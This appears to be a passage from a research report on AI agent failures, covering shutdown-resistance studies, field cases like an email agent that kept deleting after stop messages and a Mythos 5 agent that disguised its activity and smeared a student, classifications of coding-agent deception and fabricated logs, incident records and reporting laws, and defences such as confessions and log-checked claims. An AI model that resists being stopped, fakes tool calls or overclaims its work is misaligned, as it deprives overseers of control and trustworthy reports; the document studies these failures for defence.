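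tom-assistant also says on its blog, *Tom's Notes*, that it keeps every post in draft for at least 24 to 48 hours, a rule meant to prevent hasty reactions. Yet the post about SecretSpectre's warning is dated 7 March, a day after the flag, and begins with "Today". The agent may have broken its rule, adopted it later, or dated the post by its draft. In any case, a rule that the agent applies to itself gives outsiders no way to stop it.

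Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' use of the string and their attempts to identify him. In an interview with journalist Bill Adair, summarised in Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة*, he accepted full responsibility for the agent's mistakes. He also expressed some regret about its effect on editors, who seemed "really quite disoriented and terrified", as quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026).

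Some Wikipedia editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person posing as an agent. One replied that this made no difference to how they should respond. That is right for deciding whether to block an account, but the distinction matters when judging whether an AI model resisted being stopped.

### An agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had started emptying her inbox. She had told it to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without asking. She messaged it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

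Yue said the real inbox was so big that the harness had to summarise the conversation, and that the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval. This plausibly explains why the agent started deleting, and it makes the case an example of a lost instruction.

It doesn't explain why the agent ignored the new messages, which Yue sent after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held them while the agent worked. If a stop message waits for one minute, an agent that deletes five emails a second will delete 300 more. Or the model may have read the messages and continued anyway. The session transcript would show which happened.

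When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence of defiance, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, and agents tend to accept blame too easily, as GPT-5 did in the AI Village's egg game.

### When agents can't tell that they have finished

An agent may also keep going when no one has told it to stop, because it can't tell that its work is done. Kozobarich found that agents in the AI Village lack a stable sign that they have reached a goal. A coding agent can run the tests, but an agent that has to reduce poverty or raise awareness has no such check. It has to choose its own signs of progress, and producing more material is an easy one.

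In one session, the organisers gave the agents a way to ask people to do physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. Claude Opus 4 suggested an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule spanning 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the previous ones, but the plan became too large to carry out.

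Kozobarich describes a similar result from an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents kept adding to it even after warning each other about getting bogged down in procedure.

Agents can also stop too early. After a series of short sessions with technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress, then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. When one agent said it was finishing for the day, others sometimes did the same. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

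That reminder shows how the harness can make stopping harder. An agent may correctly decide that it has finished, but the harness then prompts it to do more. Ash, for instance, kept declaring that it was done responding, but each new message started it again. A scheduled check can also restart an agent whose operator told it to stop in an earlier conversation, unless the harness cancels the schedule or the agent still has the instruction in memory.

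### What the shutdown studies may show

Laboratory studies test shutdown resistance more directly. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a simple task, even when instructed to allow it. Later tests found the same behaviour in other models, at rates that depended heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions.

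Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is self-preservation, meaning that a model acts to keep itself running. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, which fits this explanation. However, Ash deleted its own memory and persona files for an impostor, which it probably would not have done if agents had a strong general drive to survive. Ash ran on a different model from the ones Palisade tested, so its behavior doesn't rule out self-preservation in those models.

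An agent may resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its task once it is off, even if it doesn't value its own existence. Training that rewards completed tasks could encourage this, and MJ Rathbun's habit of listing a maintainer's refusal among its technical obstacles looks similar. If this is the cause, resistance should mostly disappear when the agent has nothing left to finish, though it would be no less dangerous until then.

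Unclear instructions may explain much of the laboratory behaviour. If an agent is told both to complete some problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, it has to decide which instruction matters more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's test with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. In Palisade's later experiments, wording also made a large difference, but clearer instructions didn't eliminate the resistance in every model.

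The replays of the Mythos 5 attack support the same conclusion, though they tested an order not to attack rather than a shutdown. The agent usually stopped when given a clear order, but not when it had to infer from facts that it should stop.

A model may also be imitating its training text, which contains plenty of fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off and many complaints from people who were banned from websites. TomWikiAssist's complaint closely resembles what an angry blocked editor might write, including the list of rules. Gizmodo similarly describes the agent as "performing personhood at the behest of its owner". Imitation explains a dramatic blog post better than it explains interference with a shutdown during a dull task, which Palisade tested.

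More than one of these explanations may be true. An ambiguous instruction can allow an agent to keep working, while its training makes it inclined to do so. Experiments can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as whether any work remains, whether the shutdown is permanent or which instruction has priority. In the field cases, several of these changed at once, and the transcript is missing for most of them.

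### Where the field cases fit

| Case | Attempt to stop or correct the agent | What followed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's email agent | An instruction to wait for approval | It began deleting after a summary left out the instruction | Lost the instruction, if Yue's explanation is right |
| Yue's email agent | Messages telling it to stop | It kept deleting | Possibly never reached the model |
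| TomWikiAssist | The block | It complained and wrote blog posts, but did not get around the block | Argued |
| TomWikiAssist | The string | The operator apparently changed the code, and the agent told others how to avoid the string | Action to prevent a stop, apparently by the operator, with an unclear part for the agent |
| HermeneuticMind | Warnings, then a block | It ignored the warnings and stopped without arguing | Unclear |
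| AI Village agents looking for a missing document | People told them it had never existed | They treated the correction as gaslighting | Argued |
| Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's test | A public warning about its code | It disguised its earlier activity and considered a new identity | Acted to prevent a stop |
| MJ Rathbun after the attack on Shambaugh | None from its operator, who left it running for six days | It continued | None of the four |

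Mythos 5 is the clearest case of an agent acting to prevent people from stopping what it was doing. But it was trying to get past a maintainer who could reject its code, and only the institute could switch it off.

People also can't tell an agent to stop until they notice it. In October 2026, Willison reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, had searched its sites for unauthorised activity by "rogue" OpenAI agents and found some.

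## How are these failures recorded and classified?

A failure is recorded only if somebody notices it and writes it down. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, found the OpenAI agents on its sites because it went looking for them. The value of a record also depends on what the person who wrote it could see. A maintainer sees an agent's messages but not the instructions the agent was given.

### What each kind of record can establish

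| Kind of record | The agent's reasoning | The operator | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's account with activity data | Only what the agent published | Can show that software was running the account, but not who decided what it did | First-hand and detailed, but from an interested party |
| Public project logs | Only what the agent wrote in comments | An account name, which may belong to someone else | Every change and reversal, but not the hours people lost |
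| Evaluator's technical report | Full transcripts, and sometimes replays | Known, because the evaluator ran the agent | What left the test systems, but less about the people it reached |
| Laboratory's search of its own transcripts | Full transcripts, and sometimes measurements inside the model | Known | Only the cases that the search finds |
| Incident database | Nothing beyond its sources | Whoever the sources name | Whatever the sources claim |

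Shambaugh published the data behind his finding that the agent MJ Rathbun was active for 59 hours, so readers can repeat the analysis. According to The Shamblog, he also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which can hint at where an operator lives. He thinks the plot mostly showed when American users were active, because the agent spent much of its time replying to people. He asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not what instructions they had given the agent.

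Public logs are harder to dispute, but they can be removed. After the July hacking test, UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. This protected other users, but outsiders now have to rely more on the institute's description of what happened.

The institute also withheld the name of the project its agent had attacked. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, later identified it as myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned its maintainer about the harmful code, and the agent used a second account to discredit him. Withholding the project's name meant that outsiders couldn't ask the people involved for their side, though there are good reasons to keep such names private.

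A laboratory can search far more material than anyone else but still miss cases. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

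Recovering four known cases is a fairly weak test of the search. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Anthropic also knew what those cases looked like when it designed the search. One of its monitors had already accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing real was at stake, so a reviewing model might make the same mistake.

Incident databases collect other people's reports. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue whose editors group news articles and other documents under numbered incidents. Its *Incident 1373* covers the matplotlib case and links to six reports. Four are Shambaugh's posts, and a fifth is an article that its publisher has retracted. Counting these as six independent sources would repeat the AI Village agents' mistake about the Heifer claim.

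### How records go wrong

The technology news site Ars Technica published the retracted article, about the attack on Shambaugh, on 13 February 2026. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. Techdirt reproduces his complaint that Ars Technica hadn't contacted him and that the quotations "appear to be AI hallucinations themselves". Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated them. An agent had also attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh that same week.

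The only reason given in the first retraction notice was that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh worried on The Shamblog that people would take this to mean the facts of the wider story were wrong, and wrote that this had already happened. He asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had retracted the article.

Futurism reported that Ars Technica had dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards. Shambaugh thought accountability had worked in this case because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect, neither of which was true of MJ Rathbun.

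Two databases recorded the retraction differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* lists ChatGPT as the only AI system involved. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which automatically collects and classifies incidents from the news, also lists an experimental tool built on Claude Code in its entry *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). An automatic classifier at the AI Incident Database labelled the main cause of the false quotations as "human" and the error as unintentional. That is defensible, because a person published the quotations without checking them, but a researcher who searched only for misinformation caused by AI would miss the case.

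The OECD monitor made a more serious mistake about the agent that attacked myNetwork. The summary in its entry, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack*, describes the agent as "developed by a British government lab". Anthropic developed the model, and the British institute was testing it. The AI that wrote the summary may have confused the organisation running the agent with the one that developed the model. The error was present on 21 August 2026, though the OECD may have corrected it since. The entry labels the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view, but anyone using the entry to count incidents by developer would still assign this one to the wrong organisation.

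The same entry classifies the attempted attack as economic and reputational harm that had already occurred, but UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The difference depends partly on the definition of harm, since Demir could reasonably count an attempt to discredit him as harm.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* names the developers and the institute correctly, but its list of implicated AI systems includes GitHub and "supply chains", just as the matplotlib entry lists matplotlib itself. According to the description, no harm was identified, but another field lists software developers among those "harmed". A person reading one entry can work out what the editors meant, but a program counting thousands of entries would wrongly count matplotlib, a plotting library, as an AI system involved in an attack on its maintainer.

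Records can also go out of date. A database entry written in August could have accurately quoted the explanation Anthropic gave for its incidents in July and still be misleading by October, because the company withdrew that explanation in September.

People also sometimes tamper with material that others will use as a record. Shambaugh found that chatbots often stopped when he asked them to research his case. Two readers suggested that this happened because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with the string that makes Claude refuse, which Wikipedia editors also used on TomWikiAssist. If so, a monitor that uses Claude to read sources could fail on the cases where people were most hostile to the agent.

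### What never gets recorded

Some failures stay hidden because nobody has a reason to look. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud storage for 35 megabytes of test data. The agent chose a large commercial database at $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer discovered this six months later, from a bill of about $2,400. A less visible error, such as a wrong comment in a code file, might never be discovered.

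People are more likely to report serious failures than minor ones, so recorded failures are worse on average than failures overall. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures, 50 of them serious, and people report 30% of the serious ones but only 1% of the rest. The record will contain 15 serious failures and about 10 minor ones, so roughly 60% of recorded cases will be serious, compared with 5% of all failures. Al Hasan and Biswas rated nearly 60% of their recorded failures as high or critical in severity, and they acknowledge that issue trackers are biased towards severe and visible problems.

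The same bias hides how common minor failures are. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of work reports against session logs and found that more than a third contained a false claim, whether or not anyone had complained. Almost all of these would be too minor for news coverage.

Even serious cases can go unnoticed until something else prompts a search. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months. In August, Anthropic found another that dated from January.

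The AI Incident Database groups similar events involving the same system under the first one reported, so further invented bug reports from the same system might not add to the total. It also assigns a single incident number to the 19 unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's test. A rising count of incidents could therefore reflect more failures, more searching for them or a change in how editors group them.

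### Which reporting laws apply

Few of the cases would clearly require a report under the AI laws in force in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices. A coding assistant or wiki editor would usually fall outside this category. The EU also postponed the high-risk rules days before most of them were due to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, dates the amending law to 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028.

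Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had a separate duty, which the amendment left in place, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A useless patch in Fedora's installer falls far short of this. The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests come closer, but lawyers could dispute whether the damage was serious enough and whether the duty covers a model under test.

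The amendment also gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose maker developed the underlying general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the office will receive serious incident reports about some of these systems. These rules could cover a product like Claude Code, where one company makes both the model and the harness. They would fit OpenClaw poorly, because each operator chooses a model from another company.

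California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's conduct in UK AISI's test probably doesn't qualify, because the model deceived a software maintainer, not its developer, Anthropic.

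Other laws may apply to the harm, whatever caused it. If a company's agent gave a stranger someone's bank details, as Jarvis did in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, European data-protection law could require the company to notify a regulator. But a hobbyist who runs an agent for personal use generally has no such duty, and the AI-specific duties don't apply to hobbyists either. MJ Rathbun's operator could therefore stay silent until deciding to come forward.

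### A classification of 547 failures

Al Hasan and Biswas built the most detailed classification of coding-agent failures from research papers and public issue reports. They screened 68,816 papers published in 22 leading venues between 2020 and 2025. Keyword searches reduced these to 2,302, and a majority vote by three open-weight language models left 462. The researchers read those, kept 148, and found 37 more by following citations. They also collected 16,586 issues from the public repositories of 13 coding models and tools. The same three models selected 789 of these, and three people confirmed that 547 described real safety failures.

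The first author drafted categories from the papers, then read 118 issues to add failures that the papers hadn't covered. Two other coders learned the scheme by labelling 100 issues together. They then labelled test sets of 30 and 39 issues independently, with agreement scores of 0.93 and 1.00 against the first author. This score, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

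(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two coders agree on 95% of issues and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is 0.65/0.70 ≈ 0.93. The high scores show that the coders had learned to apply the categories as the first author did, but not that someone without the training would do the same. After the tests, the three coders labelled the remaining issues independently and discussed disagreements until they all agreed.

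The classification has 33 types of failure in seven broad groups. An issue could have several labels, so the label counts add up to more than 547.

| Type | What it covers | Incidents | Share of 547 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | Ignoring an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% | 2 |
| Destructive operations | Deleting data or code without permission | 134 | 24.5% | 0 |
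| Authorization bypass | Getting around access limits | 100 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Contextual forgetting | Losing track of the project's state or earlier instructions | 89 | 16.3% | 1 |
| Deception | Claiming an action or investigation without evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% | 0 |
| Fabrication | Forging evidence of completed work, such as a log | 53 | 9.7% | 0 |
| False assurance | Presenting flawed or unchecked work with great confidence | 50 | 9.1% | 0 |
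| Inconsistency | Explaining code in a way that doesn't match what it does | 34 | 6.2% | 4 |
| Evasive repair | Hiding an error instead of fixing it | 13 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Package hallucination | Importing software that doesn't exist | 1 | 0.2% | 6 |

One agent changed a configuration file against orders and then repeatedly claimed to have undone the change. The coders labelled this deception. Another agent caused a crash and invented a history of code changes to explain it, which was fabrication. A third presented code with 16 serious security flaws as ready for use, which was false assurance.

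"Deception" has a weaker meaning here than in the case of Mythos 5's invented supporters. The coders looked only at the agent's output, not its intent, and could label a claim deceptive even if nobody believed it. Most of the 86 cases could equally be called overclaiming.

Al Hasan and Biswas report 189 incidents by adding the counts for deception, fabrication and false assurance. Because one issue can have all three labels, the number of separate incidents could be anywhere from 86 to 189, or 16% to 35% of the total. They also name deception as one of the four main risks, although contextual forgetting has three more incidents than deception.

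A second set of labels, for what the agent did during each type of task, gives different totals. It includes 60 fabrications during bug fixing alone, compared with 53 in the entire first set, and 133 instances of deception during bug fixing and explanation tasks, compared with 86. The second set may include several actions from one incident or use looser definitions. Numbers from the two sets shouldn't be combined.

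Only one report describes an invented package, which is surprising because the models that Dasu and colleagues tested readily accepted such names. One possible explanation is that installing a package that doesn't exist usually fails at once, so the developer corrects the name without reporting it. A false claim of success is more likely to cause damage later and make someone angry enough to report it.

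The study is less reliable on causes, because public reports rarely include a session transcript and some of the evidence consists of agents' confessions, such as "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it". These confessions are weak evidence, as with Yue's email agent. The coders attributed 244 incidents to a failure to prioritize instructions correctly, 136 to hallucination and 122 to the pursuit of easy measures of success, again with overlaps.

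Al Hasan and Biswas also tried to separate faults in the model from faults in the surrounding software. Of 15 sampled incidents, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software. With so few cases, the model's true share could plausibly be from about a third to more than four fifths.

The incidents come from developers using agents on their own projects, and the monthly figures end in January 2026, just as OpenClaw began to spread. The data show which failures users report about coding tools, but not how often those failures happen or what unsupervised agents do in strangers' projects.

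### Sorting cases by who governs the agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, instead groups systems by the rules that all the interacting agents share, because those rules determine who can act when something goes wrong.

| Tier | Shared rules | Example | Who could correct a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
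| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | AI Village agents talking among themselves | The organisers |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common set of rules | Buying and selling agents in an online marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace through its rules |
| Open environment | No common authority | Agents from unrelated operators meeting on the internet | Each operator for its own agent, with nobody responsible for the rest |

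The claim that Heifer had endorsed the benefits tool shows how the two schemes differ. Classified by kind of error, it was an overclaim that picked up fabricated details, and it was equally false in an agent's memory and in an email to a charity. Classification by governance separates these two cases, because the village's organisers could have corrected every memory file but had no control over the charities' inboxes.

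A company that builds coding agents would learn more from the first scheme. If many incidents involve forged test logs, the company can check each claim of a passing test against the commands that ran. The Australian scheme would help more in deciding where to deploy an agent, but it puts a forged log and an honest mistake in the same tier if they happen in the same place.

A system can also change tiers by accident, as Anthropic's hacking tests did when a configuration error connected them to the internet. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which agents working under shared rules reach the open web without their operators realising.

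Neither scheme fully covers the matplotlib case. Al Hasan and Biswas define fabrication as forging evidence of completed work, which doesn't include inventing a thought and attributing it to a maintainer. Reid and colleagues focus on agents dealing with other agents, but Shambaugh is a person. The open tier still describes his situation well, because he couldn't tell who was responsible for the agent or appeal to an authority that controlled it.

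### Classifying the Fedora case

The first step is to decide what counts as one incident. At Fedora, the agent assigned itself bugs, closed some too early, blamed a fault on firmware and submitted the installer patch. Someone classifying these actions could count them as one incident or as dozens. The patch is a good example because it reached a release.

| Axis | Best label | Evidence | Another reasonable label |
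|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the false claim | Hallucinated technical explanation | The agent described the patch as a fix for a failed installation, but the change had no apparent connection with it | Overclaiming, if the agent implied that it had investigated or tested the fix |
| Cause | Model error, left unchecked by the operator | The agent kept producing plausible reasons, and no person seems to have reviewed them | Deliberate misuse, if somebody was using the agent to build trust before an attack |
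| Who was affected | Anaconda's maintainers, and users still waiting for a fix | The maintainers spent time on the patch and later removed it | The account's owner too, if someone stole the account |
| Degree of autonomy | Probably high, but unconfirmed | The agent worked across many bugs and answered objections | Unknown, because nobody has published its instructions |

On the first axis, Al Hasan and Biswas's categories would probably classify the message as "false assurance", because the agent confidently presented an unchecked fix. Their definition of deception includes claiming to have investigated an issue without evidence of doing so, so a coder who thinks that explaining a bug implies having investigated it would classify the same message as deception. The agent's transcript would show whether it had looked at the relevant kernel code.

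The biggest disagreement is over the cause, which depends on who was in control. Under the scheme that labelled the Ars Technica case, one coder could enter "AI, unintentional" and another "human, intentional" after reading the same mailing-list messages. The choice also affects who is recorded as a victim. The account's owner is a victim if someone stole the account, but otherwise may be the operator who caused the trouble.

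It is easy to overstate how autonomous an agent was. Al Hasan and Biswas record visible signs of autonomy, such as whether an agent could change files and run commands. These signs show what an agent could do without asking, but not how often a person instructed it. A person could have given the Fedora agent a new instruction before every reply, and nobody has published activity data for it like Shambaugh's for MJ Rathbun.

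If two coders agree 80% of the time on each of four axes, and their disagreements are independent, they will give the same complete classification only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Here the disagreements are linked, because a stolen account would change the answers on both cause and victims. A coder who marks the operator as "unknown" avoids guessing on both axes, and can fill them in if the login records ever become public.

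## What can the people who build and run agents do?

A false claim starts in the model, passes into the agent's report or memory, and then reaches other people. Model developers control the first stage, and harness builders control most of the second. Operators decide what the agent can send outside its machine, and they are often the only people who can stop the agent after a false claim gets out.

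### Rewarding doubt and admissions of failure

Developers can discourage guessing by penalising wrong answers. They can also give "I don't know" a fraction *r* of the point for a right answer during training, while a wrong answer still earns nothing. Guessing then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is greater than *r*.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values of *r* can cut wrong answers significantly without greatly reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full credit for expressing uncertainty. Although a model could get a perfect score by never answering, Qwen3-8B mostly declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong, probably because this was the smallest change to its existing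 behaviour that earned the reward. For search agents, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets *r* separately for each question, starting from an estimate of how often the model would get it right.

Training with a fixed reward also fixes how readily the model guesses. But someone brainstorming may welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, while a maintainer would hate to receive the same guess as a bug report. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a model to follow a confidence level stated in the prompt, which an earlier method had failed to teach. All of this work is about answering questions, so it is weaker evidence about how well these methods would work when an agent reports on a day of coding.

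OpenAI has tried rewarding admissions of failure more directly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when asked, follows its answer with a second output called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, reports whether the answer followed them, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get another for admitting it.

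In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that even when a model tricks the judge of its answer, being honest with the judge of its confession is usually easier than lying. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so tricking the judge earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest confession can point to the exact line where the model cheated, which the judge can easily check. If the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than lying about it.

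An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of set lengths and learned to print false word counts after them. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting these failures, but the model's confessions improved and eventually disclosed nearly all of the failures.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Read literally, that figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

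Most missed confessions happened because the model was confused, not because it was hiding something. This makes confessions less useful against overclaiming, because an agent that wrongly thinks it ran the full test suite will probably repeat the mistake in its confession. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly about the rules it was asked about and never mention a problem nobody asked about. A confession only reveals bad behaviour, so someone still has to read it and act.

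Evidence about honesty training in general is also somewhat discouraging. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models came out after that, yet gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. Nobody knows how the models would have done without the training, and the tasks in OverclaimBench were long but possible, so what models learn from impossible tasks may not have carried over. Still, an operator can't assume that a model trained to admit failure will do so.

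### Making each claim point to the log

A harness builder can require the agent to cite a log entry for every action it reports, then have a separate program compare each reported action with its entry. For the date bug, the project's instructions for the job might include a fixed list of things to report on, including a test on the oldest supported version of the language.

| Agent's claim | Entry cited | What the entry contains | Result |
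|---|---|---|---|
| I reproduced the bug with 29 February 2028 | 12 | The program's output, showing 1 March | Accepted |
| I corrected the leap-year check | 19 | An edit, still present in the final file | Accepted |
| The full test suite passes | 23 | A command that ran one test, which passed | Rejected |
| I read the three other files that use this function | 27 | A search that returned the names of the files but not their contents | Rejected |
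| Nothing about the oldest supported version | None | No such test anywhere in the log | Missing |

The harness returns the last three rows to the agent, which can do the missing work or correct the report. An honest report would read: "I reproduced the bug and corrected the leap-year check. The new test passes. I have not run the full suite, read the other three files or tested on the oldest supported version." A maintainer could use that report even though the job is unfinished.

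Entries 23 and 27 are real, so a program that checked only whether the citations existed would have accepted both claims. The program also has to compare each claim with what the cited entry contains. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues built a checker called Sauron that does this (*Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, 2026). One model searches the log and the final files, then proposes findings and cites a source for each. A second step retrieves that source and tests the finding against it. It compares exact values mechanically and gives anything that needs interpretation to a model that sees only the finding and the cited passage. Only findings that pass can support a verdict. In one example, an agent had announced that a spending report was up to date. The report gave Amazon purchases as $1,147, but the account data in the log came to $1,832.48.

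The researchers tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent. One run in each pair contained a planted failure, such as an invented claim or an action that silently didn't work, and the other was clean.

| Checker | What it had access to | Failures caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Log and final state | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
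| Gandalf with the log | Log and final state | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Autorubric | The agent's response only | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Autorubric with the log | The agent's response and the log | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |

Autorubric, which by default judges only what the agent wrote, flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that model judges did poorly even when given a record of the run. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

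How useful a 2% false-alarm rate is depends on how many reports are false. Suppose a checker with Sauron's rates checks 1,000 reports, of which 370 contain a false claim, close to the share that Yang and colleagues found. It would flag about 359 of those and 13 of the others, so nearly every flag would be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 contained a false claim, it would flag about 10 of those and 20 of the others, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

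Real errors are also harder to find than planted ones. On a set of real coding runs where people had marked the errors, Sauron located 43% of the errors on average, about twice as many as the other checkers.

Checking the claims in a report won't reveal what the report leaves out, such as the unmentioned gaps in OverclaimBench. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that an evaluation needs a list, fixed in advance, to reveal omissions. In the example, that list revealed the missing version test.

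The log also has to be trustworthy, so the harness should write it somewhere the agent can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's review of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a cryptographic hash to tie each claim to its evidence and to the run that produced it, so an agent can't reuse a genuine entry from another run. The method detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap claims, evidence or runs, and added about two milliseconds. A valid receipt shows that the evidence is genuine, but not that it supports the claim. The simplest version of the paper's support check, which counts shared words, accepted all 16 claims written to fool it.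 The method also assumes that the logger is honest, which an outsider can't confirm if the operator runs it.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service the agent is using sign the record instead. If an agent posted a comment, the site that received it would sign a statement of what happened and file it in a separate public log. The record would be much harder to fake, but the method would only work with services that take part. The statement would also be encrypted for the agent's owner, so a maintainer couldn't read it without the owner's help.

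An operator who can't fully check every run could use a fast filter to choose which runs a person reviews. The simple word-pattern detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* takes about a millisecond. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. Half of its flags were wrong, and it needed examples from the same kind of work to do well. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) is meant to help the reviewer by turning a session into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and tests behind it. The paper demonstrates this on examples but doesn't measure how much time it saves.

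### Keeping doubt and source in memory

Some false claims come from the agent's notes, which a check against today's log may not catch. A harness can ask for each note in a fixed form. *Explicit, Not Longer* tests one with four fields, which might have held the Heifer refusal like this:

- Claim: Heifer International declined to use the benefits tool
- Source: Heifer's email to Claude Opus 4.1
- Certainty: asserted (the other options are hedged, rumor and unverified)
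- As of: October 2025

The study compared two versions of 60 claims, one with the doubt in labelled fields and one with it in a bracketed aside, by having models condense them into very short summaries (eight notes in 25 words or fewer). Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56% and 41%. Making the aside longer didn't help. Switching to labelled fields takes one edit to a prompt, but at these limits both models still lost the doubt in a large share of cases. The labels also helped least when a note had to record two sources that disagreed, as in Opus 4.1's memory.

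Recording a claim's source but not its certainty would probably achieve little. When Kwon reworded a flatly stated false note about Alice's access to say that a user had stated it, four of the five models approved as many or nearly as many requests as before. Wording such as "a user thinks" brought approvals to zero.

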